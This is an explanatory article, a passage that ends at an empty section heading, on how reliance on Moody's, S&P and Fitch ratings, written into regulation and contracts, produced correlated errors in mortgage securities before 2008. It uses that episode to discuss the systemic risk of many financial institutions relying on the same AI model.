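# Shared reliance on credit rating agencies before 2008 as a precedent for correlated judgment

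## Credit ratings, mortgage securities and what failed in 2007 and 2008

A credit rating agency publishes graded opinions on how likely a borrower or security is to repay. Moody's, Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave their highest grade to trillions of dollars of bonds backed by American home loans, many of them subprime, meaning made to people with weak credit records. Banks, insurers, pension funds and their regulators used those grades as a measure of safety. When house prices stopped rising and borrowers fell behind, the grades proved wrong for whole classes of bonds at once, and so did the judgment of the many institutions that had relied on them. Writers on AI and finance have since cited the episode as a warning about many institutions consulting the same AI model.

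### What a rating means

S&P and Fitch ratings run from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D, which means the borrower is already in default. Moody's uses a similar scale, written Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on down to C. S&P and Fitch subdivide most grades with pluses and minuses, and Moody's uses numbers. Ratings of BBB− or Baa3 and higher are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or junk. The agencies use the same letters to rate a railway, a city and a slice of a mortgage pool, which makes it easy for a buyer to treat AAA as meaning the same thing for all of them.

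Letter ratings measure slightly different quantities at different agencies. S&P and Fitch grade the probability of default, the chance that a bond will miss a payment. Moody's grades expected loss, which is that chance multiplied by the share of their money that holders would lose in a default. Two bonds with the same 2% chance of default can therefore have different expected losses. The expected loss is 0.8% if holders would get back 60 cents on the dollar, and 2% if they would get back nothing.

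Both quantities are tiny at the top of the scale. Moody's benchmark for Aaa is an expected loss under 0.0016% over five years, or $16 on a holding of $1 million. In *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, Levin (2010), who chaired the Senate subcommittee that investigated the agencies, put the historical figure more loosely, at under 0.05% for AAA and under 1% for BBB. Even 0.05% is only $500 on $1 million, and much of the appeal of an AAA rating was that a fund manager with a thousand bonds to watch could reasonably ignore a risk of that size.

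A rating is a forecast, so a thousand AAA bonds defaulting in the same year is much stronger evidence of faulty ratings than a single default. The agencies prefer to call their ratings "opinions". According to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, this has a legal advantage, because an agency that publishes opinions can claim free-speech protection under the US Constitution when an investor sues.

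### From investors paying to issuers paying

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, mostly for railway bonds. Poor's Publishing Company followed in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1924. Poor's and Standard merged in 1941. All of them sold manuals of ratings to investors, so the people who relied on the ratings also paid for them.

US regulators began writing credit ratings into their rules in 1936. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave Moody's, S&P and Fitch formal status as nationally recognized statistical rating organizations ("recognized agencies"). Over the next 25 years, by the Mercatus Center's count, the SEC admitted only four more firms. It published no criteria for admission and did not explain its refusals. The newcomers merged with one another or with Fitch, and by the end of 2000 only the original three were left. In the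 following years, Moody's and S&P each had about 40% of the market and Fitch about 15%, by the usual estimate. Congress pushed the SEC to admit more firms in 2006, and the number of recognized agencies soon reached ten, too late to affect the mortgage bonds already on the market.

In the early 1970s the agencies had also switched from charging investors to charging the sellers of securities. Under this arrangement, known as issuer pays, the seller chooses the agency and investors see the rating for free. Part of the usual explanation is that photocopiers let subscribers copy the agencies' manuals for people who had not bought them.

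A rating agency might inflate a grade to keep a customer. For a long time this risk looked manageable, because a company treasurer who issued a bond now and then had little hold over the agencies. Levin quoted a journalist's guess from 1995 that treasurers would rank them somewhere between the dentist and a tax audit. Mortgage securities gave customers more power, because a handful of investment banks brought deal after deal and could take the next one to another agency. A Justice Department document on Moody's quotes a managing director who said in October 2007 that the firm had to win business to stay relevant, that its reputation depended on the quality of its ratings, and that it mostly left its team heads to resolve the conflict.

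White (2010) instead emphasizes regulation in *The Credit Rating Agencies*, arguing that regulators had pushed three firms to the center of the US bond markets and so made it nearly certain that the firms' mistakes would have serious consequences for the whole financial sector. The two explanations are compatible. The issuer-pays model helps explain why errors leaned toward generosity, but not why a generous error in a New York office also became an error at a bank in Germany, which is better explained by the agencies' central position.

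### How risky loans became AAA bonds

A residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS) is a bond paid from a pool of home loans. An investment bank places several thousand loans in a trust and sells claims on the borrowers' monthly payments. The claims come in tranches, which all draw on the whole pool but are paid in a fixed order. The top tranche is paid first, and losses fall on the bottom tranche before reaching those above it.

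*Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, includes a model balance sheet for a mortgage securities deal in which 80% of the securities are rated AAA. If the pool holds $1 billion of loans, the AAA tranche is $800 million, and the other $200 million of lower-ranking claims absorb losses first. AAA holders lose nothing until the pool's losses exceed $200 million. If the pool loses $250 million, they lose $50 million, about 6% of their money.

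Losses therefore have to exceed 20% of the pool before they reach the AAA tranche. If lenders recover 60% of each bad loan by selling the house, half the borrowers could default before an AAA holder lost any money. Real deals had further protections, such as interest income beyond what the bonds paid out. So it was not absurd in principle to make AAA bonds out of mediocre loans. The weak point was house prices, because a fall in prices pushes more borrowers into default and also reduces what lenders recover on each loan.

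The tranches just above the bottom were harder to sell, so banks packaged them into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a bond paid from a pool of other debts, often the riskier tranches of RMBS. In Levin's example, a bank combines BBB securities from 100 different mortgage pools into a new pool, divides it into tranches in the same way, and takes these back to the agencies, which rate most of the new pool AAA.

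A AAA rating on a CDO built from BBB slices was much more fragile than one on the original RMBS. In a hypothetical example, the BBB slice of each mortgage pool starts to lose money once the pool has lost 5%, and is wiped out at 8%. If a few pools go bad, the lower tranches of the CDO absorb the losses. If a nationwide fall in house prices pushes losses in every pool to 8%, every BBB slice is worthless and the CDO's AAA holders lose everything, while the AAA tranche of each original RMBS is untouched. The CDO's rating therefore depended heavily on how likely the pools were to go bad together, which the agencies had to assume. Some CDOs, called synthetic, owned no bonds and only tracked the performance of named ones, so a single BBB slice could count in several deals.

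### The volume of ratings, and the failure

Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of RMBS and $736 billion of CDOs from 2000 to 2007, according to Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff. By value, 90% of the RMBS and 84% of the CDOs were rated Aaa, or about $4.2 trillion and $620 billion. By comparison, only six ordinary companies in the United States held that rating in early 2010. The RMBS total also looks strange against Moody's own benchmark for Aaa, an expected loss of 0.0016% over five years, which on $4.2 trillion is less than $70 million.

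Levin reported that the three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex securities. He also reported that Moody's and S&P each rated about 10,000 RMBS in 2006 and 2007.

Moody's and S&P both rated most deals, but for buyers the second rating was a poor check on the first. In April 2007 both firms gave AAA to the top four tranches of Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, which the Swiss bank UBS had brought to them. Six months later both downgraded the deal, and it later collapsed. Vertical was an extreme case, but the close timing of the downgrades was typical. When the mass downgrades of subprime RMBS began in July 2007, the two firms announced theirs within days of each other.

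The agencies had little data on how the newer, riskier kinds of mortgage would behave, and their forecasts failed when house prices stopped rising, with losses far above the estimates across many pools. By April 2010, according to Levin's figures, more than 90% of the AAA subprime RMBS issued in 2006 and 2007 had been downgraded to junk, although a downgrade is a revised forecast and not itself a loss.

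### Correlated judgment, and why AI brings the agencies back

Correlated judgment means that different parties tend to be wrong about the same things and in the same direction. Agreement alone doesn't count, since banks that all correctly call a bond safe do no harm. Suppose a hundred banks each wrongly accept one bad bond in twenty. If each bank does its own analysis and errs for its own reasons, about five will accept a given bad bond, and the other ninety-five will refuse it or insist on a lower price. If all hundred instead follow the same rating, which is wrong just as often, they will all recognize nineteen bad bonds in twenty as bad and all accept the twentieth. Each bank is wrong no more often than before, but no bank will refuse that twentieth bond or insist on a lower price.

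Many institutions could produce the same pattern by consulting a shared AI adviser, meaning one AI model or several with highly correlated errors. In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, Gensler and Bailey (2020) warned that broad use of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, might make finance more uniform and more fragile. According to Vereckey's summary, *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, they cited the financial sector's overreliance on S&P, Moody's and Fitch in the CDO market as an earlier case of models creating systemic risk. Gary Gensler later chaired the SEC. In *On AI in Finance*, Gensler (2026) expects the United States and China each to end up with one or two dominant language models on which much of the financial world relies. He also expects a crisis, perhaps in the 2030s, with such a model at its core. These predictions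 are an experienced regulator's hunch and aren't based on an estimate.

Other sources describe the same hazard without referring to rating agencies. In ESRB (2025), an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, calls it "model uniformity", meaning that a flaw in a shared model or data source could make many institutions fail simultaneously. The committee adds that AI did not create the problem, since risk managers already learn from the same textbooks and buy software from the same few vendors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI and forecasting, traces the formal version of the argument to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), and summarizes it as saying that institutions using the same model have perfectly correlated errors and lose the benefit of having many decision-makers. The errors are perfectly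 correlated only if each institution follows the model without adding its own judgment, and how far real users do that is an empirical question.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) discusses a scheme in which governments would license private firms to regulate AI developers. It cites the rating agencies for a different reason, as a cautionary tale about private overseers whom the state barely oversees. The paper goes too far in saying that the Inquiry Commission put the blame squarely on the agencies, because the Commission's final report also blamed lenders, bankers and regulators. The paper's concern is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the firms it oversees, but correlated judgment can arise without capture. Even if the three agencies had been completely honest, their mistakes would still have reached everyone who relied on them. The same would be true of an honest AI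 model that both banks and their supervisors consult.

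## How rules and contracts made the same ratings everyone's measure of risk

Regulators began relying on ratings in the early 1930s, as the Depression pulled down bond prices. Histories of this reliance often start with the 1936 ban on banks buying junk bonds, but the law professor Frank Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets*, goes back to 1930, when the Federal Reserve Banks started using ratings to examine banks' bond holdings. An official at the New York Fed devised a way to reduce a whole portfolio to a single "desirability" number.

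The first formal rule followed in September 1931. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let them carry bonds rated BBB or better on their books at the price they had paid, but made them write off part of the loss on lower-rated bonds. A bank that had paid $1,000 for a bond now trading at $700 could keep reporting $1,000 if the bond was rated BBB, but had to report some of the loss if it was rated BB. The letter grade in a publisher's manual therefore affected how solvent a bank looked, at a time when many banks were failing.

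The 1936 ruling went further and banned purchases. It referred banks to "recognized rating manuals" and, in doubtful cases, required support from at least two. Of about 2,000 publicly traded bond issues, more than 1,000 failed the test. Bankers objected that ratings only described a borrower's past, and that banks would now feel safe holding a bond because of its grade. The Missouri Bankers Association called the delegation of investment judgment to private agencies "unprecedented in our history". In May the Comptroller, J.F.T. O'Connor, told bankers in California that responsibility still lay with each bank's directors and that his office did not mean to hand it to the rating services. In practice, directors kept the power to reject well-rated bonds but could no longer buy a poorly rated one, however sound they thought it.

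Until then, the agencies had rated only bonds already on the market. Now a company that hoped to sell bonds to banks had a reason to get a rating first.

### Insurers, brokers and money market funds

State insurance regulators followed in 1951, when their national association adopted higher capital requirements for insurers' lower-rated bonds. By the late 1990s, according to Partnoy, insurers had to set aside 0.3% of the value of a bond rated A− or better, 1% for BBB, 2% for BB and 4.5% for B, rising to 30% for a bond in default.

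The next rules applied to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. They have to hold a cushion of capital, and when calculating it they must reduce the value of each security they own by a percentage called a haircut. In 1975 the SEC made the haircut on a bond depend on its rating, so it had to decide whose ratings to accept. According to the Mercatus Center, the SEC worried that a bogus firm might sell AAA grades to anyone who paid and give DDD grades to anyone who didn't. It created the category of recognized agency to keep such firms out. SEC staff later explained that the most important test for recognition was whether the main users of ratings already considered an agency credible. New firms found this test hard to pass because many users wanted ratings only from agencies the SEC had recognized.

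Other regulators also used the SEC's list. In the late 1990s, Partnoy found more than 1,000 references to recognized agencies in a database of securities regulations and related documents.

Congress brought ratings into the mortgage market with the Secondary Mortgage Market Enhancement Act of 1984, to help private firms sell mortgage securities that had no government guarantee. The act let federally chartered banks, pension funds, and many state-chartered banks and insurers invest in a mortgage security on the same terms as Treasury bonds if at least one recognized agency gave it one of the top two grades, AA or higher. States could opt out for their own institutions until October 1991, and 21 did.

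Money market funds buy short-term debt and try to keep their shares worth exactly $1, so savers treat them much like bank accounts. In 1991, after several companies had defaulted on short-term debt in 1989 and 1990, the SEC tightened its ratings rule for these funds. It limited debt with second-tier ratings to 5% of a fund's assets, and to 1% for any one second-tier borrower.

### The 2001 capital rule and Basel II

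The rule that mattered most for American banks' mortgage securities is usually called the Recourse Rule. Bank regulators first proposed tying capital requirements to ratings in 1994, and did so again in 1997 and 2000. They published the final rule in the Federal Register in November 2001 as *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001), and it took effect on January 1, 2002.

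US banks had to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The 2001 rule based a securitization tranche's risk weight on its rating, so the capital required was the amount held times the risk weight times 8%. The requirements for $100 million of securities were as follows.

| Rating | Risk weight | Capital needed on $100 million | Multiple of the AAA requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
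| AAA or AA | 20% | $1.6 million | 1 |
| A | 50% | $4 million | 2.5 |
| BBB | 100% | $8 million | 5 |
| BB | 200% | $16 million | 10 |

A bank therefore needed five times as much capital for BBB securities as for the same amount of AAA securities, and ten times as much for BB. Tranches rated below BB, or not rated at all, were not in the table and usually faced harsher treatment. For some of them, a bank needed a dollar of capital for every dollar it held.

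Ordinary home mortgages had a weight of 50%. A bank that sold $100 million of its own mortgages and bought $100 million of AAA securities backed by very similar mortgages could cut its capital requirement from $4 million to $1.6 million. The lower requirement had some logic, since holders of the AAA tranche were the last to lose money and the loans usually came from many parts of the country, but it made sense only if the ratings were right.

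Several commenters on the draft had doubts about using ratings to set bank capital. They pointed out that the agencies did not design ratings for this purpose, and that a bank arranging a securitization was paying for the rating that would determine its own capital requirement. The regulators answered that investors relied on ratings, which disciplined the agencies and gave the regulators confidence in using ratings too. This reasoning is close to circular, because one reason investors relied on ratings was that regulators used them.

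The rule's definition of a traded security rests on the same assumption. A security counted as traded if there was a reasonable expectation that an outside investor might soon buy it, or lend against it, "relying on the rating". One agency's rating was enough for a traded security, but an untraded one needed at least two, so the regulators required a second rating only where they did not expect investors to be relying on the first.

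The regulators did act on one warning from commenters, who said the draft would encourage banks to shop around for ratings by letting them use the highest one on a traded security. The final rule made banks use the lowest rating. It also required that rating to be current, so a downgrade could immediately raise the capital a bank needed.

Basel II, the international agreement on bank capital reached in 2004, gave highly rated tranches nearly the same weights as the 2001 rule, which drew on an early draft of the agreement. US commercial banks were still following the 2001 rule when the crisis began in 2007 because Basel II was not yet in force for them, so Basel II can't directly explain what they held. The 2001 rule did not cover the big investment banks, but the economist Stephen Miller (2023) notes in *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis* that a 2004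 change to the SEC's capital rule put them under Basel II's weights.

### Ratings in private contracts

Many users of ratings had no legal obligation to use them. Pension trustees often wrote a minimum rating into a fund manager's mandate, and lenders wrote ratings into loan terms. In swaps, which are contracts to exchange streams of payments, the collateral each party had to post often depended on its credit rating. Ratings are convenient in contracts because both sides can look them up and a court can tell whether one has fallen.

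A good rating could also replace other protections. In *Credit Rating Agencies In the Crosshairs* (2010), the financial writer Martin Mayer quotes former Treasury secretary Henry Paulson, who told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that firms had entered into contracts "without the usual margins" because of a triple-A rating. Margin is collateral that protects one side of a contract if the other can't pay, so it is most useful when the protected side has misjudged the other.

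Mandates written in letter grades could also be evaded. In one deal from the 1990s that Partnoy describes, investors received a high yield on a basket of junk bonds held in a trust, and the deal defaulted if any one bond did. S&P at first wanted to rate the trust by its weakest bond, which seems right, but the bankers got around this objection and obtained a higher rating. Deals like this let investors whose mandates allowed only highly rated securities take on the risk of junk bonds.

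### Supervisors without a measure of their own

Supervisors judge a bank's safety mainly by its capital ratio, which is capital divided by risk-weighted assets. After 2001, the denominator depended directly on the ratings of the bank's mortgage securities. Suppose a bank held $10 billion of AAA securities that were really no safer than BBB. The rule would have required $160 million of capital against them, although their true risk warranted $800 million. A supervisor could not have seen this $640 million gap in the reported ratio and would have made the same mistake as the bank, because both relied on the same ratings.

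The 2001 rule let regulators override a rating they thought inappropriate, but an examiner would have needed a separate estimate of the security's risk to do so, and using ratings had spared regulators from making one. Regulators also reminded banks, much as O'Connor had in 1936, that they still had to manage their own risks even if they met the capital rule.

The GAO's *Securities And Exchange Commission* (2010), a report by the audit office of Congress, describes a 2006 law meant to improve ratings through accountability, transparency and competition. The law put the recognized agencies under SEC oversight but barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. There was a case for the ban, since ratings made by a government-approved method would have looked even more official, and the agencies' methods might have become more alike. But the ban meant that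 the SEC could not order an agency to change a bad assumption about house prices, though it could ask how the agency handled conflicts of interest. The SEC issued its rules under the law in June 2007, a month before the mass downgrades began.

In January 2010 Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, told the Inquiry Commission that many regulators, including the SEC, had "assumed that AAA-rated securities would remain liquid". "Such reliance was mistaken," she said, in testimony that Mayer quotes. A security is liquid if its owner can sell it quickly without a big loss. Neither a probability of default nor an expected loss measures that. So the error was partly different from trusting a bad forecast, because the SEC had treated the ratings as a measure of liquidity, which the agencies had not set out to grade.

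Investors had little chance of holding the agencies to account in court. An accountant whose opinion appears in the documents for a securities sale normally has to consent to its use, and investors can sue if the opinion is misleading. An SEC rule exempted recognized agencies from both the consent requirement and this liability. The agencies also claimed free-speech protection. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected an investor's claim against S&P's parent company and found the investor's reliance on the rating "not reasonable". Mayer notes that S&P warned readers not to rely on its ratings when making investment decisions. This advice was sensible for investors who had a choice, but a bank calculating its capital under the 2001 rule had to use the ratings.

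### Why so many institutions used the same ratings

Partnoy argues that regulators had turned ratings into permits, or "regulatory licenses". He illustrates this with meat grading. A private meat grader has to be accurate, because buyers will stop paying for its seal if they keep getting bad steaks. If the government then decides that people may buy only Grade A meat, and that only a few approved graders may award the grade, sellers need the seal whether or not it is accurate. The graders' income now depends more on staying approved than on judging meat well. On this view, a good bond rating was valuable because it reduced the cost of complying with a rule, even if it told investors nothing new.

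Under the 2001 rule, a bank needed $6.4 million less capital to hold $100 million of securities if they were rated AAA instead of BBB. If capital costs a bank 10 percentage points a year more than borrowing, which is only a guess, the higher rating was worth about $640,000 a year. Mayer reports testimony that one agency charged 4.75 basis points, or $47,500 on $100 million, to rate the top tranches of an RMBS. The saving would be smaller for a bank with capital to spare, and an investor not subject to a capital rule would save nothing.

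Partnoy's theory fits much of the history. Ratings became more important in the 1930s, just after a crash that had damaged their credibility, and again after the mid-1970s, as more rules used them. European companies, which faced fewer such rules, often did without ratings. Partnoy was writing in 1999, before the mortgage boom, so he wasn't fitting his theory to the crisis. He overlooks the insurers' rule of 1951 when he says that no major new ratings rule appeared between 1940 and 1973, but this error does little to weaken his theory.

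His evidence on money market funds is weaker than it looks. He cites a 1992 Federal Reserve paper by Leland Crabbe and Mitchell Post, which found that the funds' holdings of second-tier debt fell from $24.7 billion in late 1989 to $23 million at the end of 1991. The extra yield on this debt over first-tier debt more than doubled between June 1990 and February 1991. But the funds had already cut their holdings to $13.8 billion, or 4.2% of assets, in the first half of 1990, before the SEC proposed its 5% limit in July. They then sold down almost to zero, though the rule would have let them keep far more. The rule probably contributed, but fear of further defaults and bad publicity must explain much of the fall.

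Some of Partnoy's best material comes from a 1995 speech by Thomas McGuire, a Moody's executive. McGuire called regulators' use of ratings a "chronic sickness" and described how an agency could lower its standards so that insurers could hold junk bonds without the full capital charge. He argued that the agency would lose no credibility "because there is no one to be misled", since the insurers knew what they were buying. If that was common, some institutions bought the same overrated bonds because they had the same incentive, rather than because they made the same error of judgment. Their losses would still arrive together, but better information about the bonds would have done little to prevent them.

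In *The Worst Regulation in History*, Jeffrey Friedman and Wladimir Kraus argue that the 2001 rule was dangerous because it pushed every bank the same way. In their view, a regulator who rewards every bank for holding the same assets removes the variety in their mistakes, so a single mistake by the regulator hits them all. They think the rule was reasonable given what people knew at the time. They report that US banks acquired nearly a quarter of the world's subprime mortgage securities in the five years after it took effect, and that banks ended up with proportionally three times as many mortgage securities as other investors.

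The timing supports this argument, at least in the United States. Miller looked for dates when the growth of CDO issuance changed abruptly. For US commercial banks, the first break came close to the public release of the 2001 rule. The investment banks, which were not subject to the rule, had no break then but had one around the SEC's 2004 change. But CDOs backed by a mixture of assets, including aircraft leases, also did badly between 2000 and 2002, and Miller notes that these losses led dealers to look for steadier collateral, which they thought they had found in housing loans. He also cites work suggesting that banks held highly rated tranches partly because they made them, and that keeping some showed other buyers the bank had confidence in its own deal.

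Miller also compared large banking groups that had sent regulators comments on the draft rule with groups that had not. During the crisis, the estimated cost of making a group solvent again rose, at its peak, by about $65 billion more on average for the groups that had commented. But banks that comment on a securitization rule are probably the ones most involved in securitization, so they might have fared worse under any capital rule.

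In *Engineering the Financial Crisis*, Friedman and Kraus blame the Basel accords more broadly, but the dates support this claim less well. The European directive that put Basel II into law came only in 2006, so European banks that bought American mortgage securities before then were at most anticipating it. Investors other than US banks acquired more than three-quarters of subprime securities, and the 2001 rule did not apply to them. Some had similar incentives under their own rules. Miller cites research showing that insurers short of capital favored highly rated tranches. Other buyers were not subject to any capital rule.

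The simplest explanation for why those buyers used ratings is that a shared rating saved work. If 500 investors each spend $20,000 to analyze the same bond properly, they spend $10 million in total on work that one agency could do once. The saving is greatest for complicated securities, since a CDO built from 100 mortgage pools can depend on hundreds of thousands of loans. Ratings could save regulators work too. Partnoy quotes a legal scholar who defended regulators' use of ratings by arguing that government officials were less well equipped to analyze securities.

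The early history supports this explanation, because investors were buying Moody's manuals two decades before any regulator told them to. Partnoy objects that by the 1990s investors had a cheaper and more current measure in the credit spread, the extra yield that investors demand on a risky bond. He wanted regulators to remove ratings from their rules and use spreads instead, and Congress ordered the removal in 2010. Spreads work well for bonds that trade every day, but many mortgage tranches rarely traded, and a buyer who relied on their prices would often have been relying on the opinions of other people who had read the rating.

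An investor might start with the rating to save work, but the rules gave a bank less reason to look beyond it. A bank that spent $20,000 analyzing a BBB tranche and concluded that it was perfectly safe still had to hold five times the AAA capital against it. If the bank decided that an AAA tranche was dangerous, its capital requirement stayed at $1.6 million per $100 million, and it could act on that conclusion only by giving up a bond that its competitors could hold with the same amount of capital.

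## How one modelling assumption entered thousands of ratings

An investment bank that wanted ratings for a mortgage deal sent the agency a file on the loans in the pool, including each borrower's credit score and the size of each loan relative to the value of the house. The bank also proposed how to divide the pool into tranches. The agency's analyst then had to assign each tranche a single letter rating based on several thousand loans.

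### From loan data to a letter

According to staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, analysts at Moody's first estimated the expected loss on the whole pool. Suppose the pool holds $1 billion of loans, 12% of the borrowers will probably default, and lenders lose 40% of each defaulted loan. The expected loss is 4.8%, or $48 million. The AAA tranche loses money only when losses on the pool are unusually high, so the analysts next estimated how far losses might stray from this average.

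That spread depends mostly on whether borrowers default together. If 5,000 borrowers each have a 12% chance of default and get into trouble for unrelated reasons, such as illness or divorce, the share who default will nearly always be between 10% and 14%. Losses will almost never exceed 6% of the pool, so a 6% cushion would make everything above it safe enough for AAA. On these numbers, most of the 20% cushion in the staff's model deal is there in case borrowers default together.

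The analyst then worked out each tranche's credit support, the share of the pool that could be lost before the tranche lost anything. The analyst used this and the spread of losses to calculate the tranche's expected loss, then compared it with Moody's benchmark for the rating the bank wanted. If the expected loss was too high, the bank could increase the credit support or accept a lower rating. Finally, the analyst took a recommendation to a committee, which voted on the rating.

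The benchmarks required great precision because the ten investment grades, from AAA to BBB−, covered default rates between only 0.02% and 0.75% a year in Fitch's historical figures. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) point out in *The Economics of Structured Finance* that the agencies had built their expertise on companies, which they could assess one at a time without asking how likely the companies were to fail together. To rate a pool of loans, the agencies had to consider how likely the loans were to default together.

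### Two bonds and one assumption

The Commission's staff illustrate the problem with two bonds, each with a 0.5 chance of default. A bank pools them and issues two tranches. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, half the risk of either bond. If the bonds always default together, the senior tranche's chance of failure rises to 0.5, the same as either bond's, and the junior tranche's falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Correlation does not change the risk of each bond, but it shifts risk from the junior tranche to the senior one.

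For two bonds with the same default probability p, and a default correlation c that runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together), the senior tranche's chance of failure is

p² + c × p(1 − p).

Coval and colleagues give an example in which each bond has a 10% chance of default. The senior tranche fails 1% of the time if defaults are independent and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Even a correlation of 0.2 raises the figure to 2.8%. If each bond defaults only 1% of the time, the range is from 0.01% to 1%, a factor of a hundred. The safer the bonds in the pool, the more the senior tranche's rating depends on the correlation the analyst assumes.

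Banks could also repeat the process with the junior tranches. In the 10% example with independent defaults, the junior tranche fails 19% of the time. If a bank pools two such tranches from separate deals and divides the new pool in the same way, the new senior tranche fails only 3.6% of the time. It looks safer than the original bonds, even though it is made entirely from their riskiest slices. If the two junior tranches always failed together, the new senior tranche would fail 19% of the time.

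### House prices as the common cause

Borrowers in Florida and Ohio mostly lose their jobs or fall ill for separate reasons, but a recession or a nationwide fall in house prices can push them into default together. An agency's view of house prices therefore largely determined how correlated it expected their defaults to be.

In 2003 Moody's introduced a model for prime and near-prime loans, which went to borrowers with good or fairly good credit. According to the Commission's staff, the model tested each pool in 1,250 economic scenarios, in which house prices rose by about 4% a year on average. Prices could still fall in some scenarios, and those mattered far more to the Aaa tranche than the average did. If the scenarios had equal weight, each counted for 0.08%. An Aaa tranche that lost 2% of its value in one scenario and nothing in the rest would then have an expected loss of 0.0016%, the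 most Moody's allowed for Aaa over five years. The safe size of an Aaa tranche therefore depended on how bad the worst few scenarios were.

Moody's phased in a version for subprime loans only in late 2006, near the end of the boom. In October 2006 another Moody's subsidiary, the forecasting firm Moody's Economy.com, predicted that national house prices would fall. The forecasters and the rating analysts worked in separate businesses, and predicting a fall is different from predicting a crash. American data since the Second World War also included no large nationwide fall from which to estimate the damage. The forecast was still a good reason to give the bad scenarios more weight, but in April 2007 Moody's was continuing to give its top rating to most of a deal like Vertical.

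Outsiders had noticed the general problem years earlier. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) quotes a 2003 book by Donald van Deventer and Kenji Imai, who complained that the usual models ignored how a shock to the whole economy makes many borrowers default at once. They suspected that model error explained more of the apparent profit in these deals "than investors would care to admit". In 2002 and 2003, CDOs backed by junk bonds already accounted for nearly 30% of Moody's downgrades of pooled securities, because the models had underestimated how badly such bonds would do in a recession.

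Even with a correct default probability, a letter rating could not show investors whether a bond was likely to default in a recession. Coval and colleagues compare a senior tranche with a catastrophe bond, which pays out unless there is a hurricane or an earthquake. The two can have the same rating, but the catastrophe bond's losses have little to do with the economy. Pooling thousands of loans averages out the risks specific to each borrower and leaves mainly the risk they share, so the senior tranche tends to fail when other investments are failing too. Investors who treated an AAA tranche like any other AAA bond were in effect selling insurance against a severe recession, and Coval and colleagues argue that they charged too little for it.

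### The same error, used twice

To rate a CDO, an agency analyst used the agency's existing ratings of the RMBS tranches in the pool rather than analysing the home loans again. Each rating was converted into a probability of default. Fitch's CDO model took these probabilities from the history of corporate bonds, in which a BBB rating meant a 3.74% chance of default over ten years. A BBB tranche of a subprime pool therefore entered the calculation much as a BBB corporate bond would.

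The analyst also had to assume how likely the RMBS tranches were to fail together. If the agency gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices, it would rate the RMBS too highly and so underestimate each tranche's chance of failure. It would also underestimate the chance that many tranches would fail at once. Both mistakes would make the CDO look safer than it was.

Coval and colleagues simulated how much such errors matter, using 40 pools of 100 bonds rated just below investment grade. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, and holders recovered half their money if it defaulted. Defaults within a pool had a correlation of 20%, and separate pools were independent. In each pool, a middle tranche took losses between 6% and 12%, and a top tranche took everything beyond that. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a second-round pool and divided it at the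 same points. The table gives the resulting ratings, without pluses and minuses, first under the original assumptions and then with one assumption changed at a time.

| Tranche | Original assumptions | Correlation 40% | Default chance 7.5% | Default chance 10% | Default chance 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, middle | BBB | BB | B | CCC | CC |
| First round, top | AAA | A | AAA | A | BBB |
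| Second round, middle | AAA | B | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale |
| Second round, top | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

When the chance of default rises from 5% to 10%, the top tranche of a first-round pool falls from AAA to A but loses only 0.01% of its expected payment. The middle tranche of the second-round pool, which also began as AAA, loses half of its expected payment. An RMBS is like the first-round pool and a CDO built from RMBS is like the second, so the same mistake about borrowers' default risk could cause large losses on an AAA-rated CDO but almost none on an AAA-rated RMBS.

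The second-round top tranche's rating drops abruptly from AAA to B. With 40 independent pools, the share of middle tranches that fail is fairly predictable, so the top tranche is very safe while that share stays well below what the tranches beneath it can absorb, and in serious danger otherwise. Coval and colleagues kept the pools independent in every test. Real mortgage pools all depended on American house prices, so CDOs faced more risk in the housing market than in the simulation.

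Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 533 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007. The average CDO held about 150 securities but was poorly diversified. About 70% of its assets were securities backed by home loans, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs that were also concentrated in housing. About three-quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006.

Earlier CDOs had held a wider mixture of assets because Moody's own model rewarded variety, according to one account that Benmelech and Dlugosz cite. After housing-related assets came to dominate CDOs, Moody's revised its method, explaining that concentrated pools were more likely to suffer many defaults at once. Moody's was right to be concerned about this, but a rough calculation by Arturo Cifuentes, who testified to the Senate in 2008, suggested that the new method's assumptions were looser than the old one's, though he did not consider it conclusive.

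Using ratings as inputs also let CDO managers gain by choosing worse securities. Two BBB tranches counted the same in the calculation even if one came from a worse pool and paid a higher yield. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, cite research by Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, who found that the mortgage securities inside CDOs performed worse than other mortgage securities.

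### Bad models or commercial pressure

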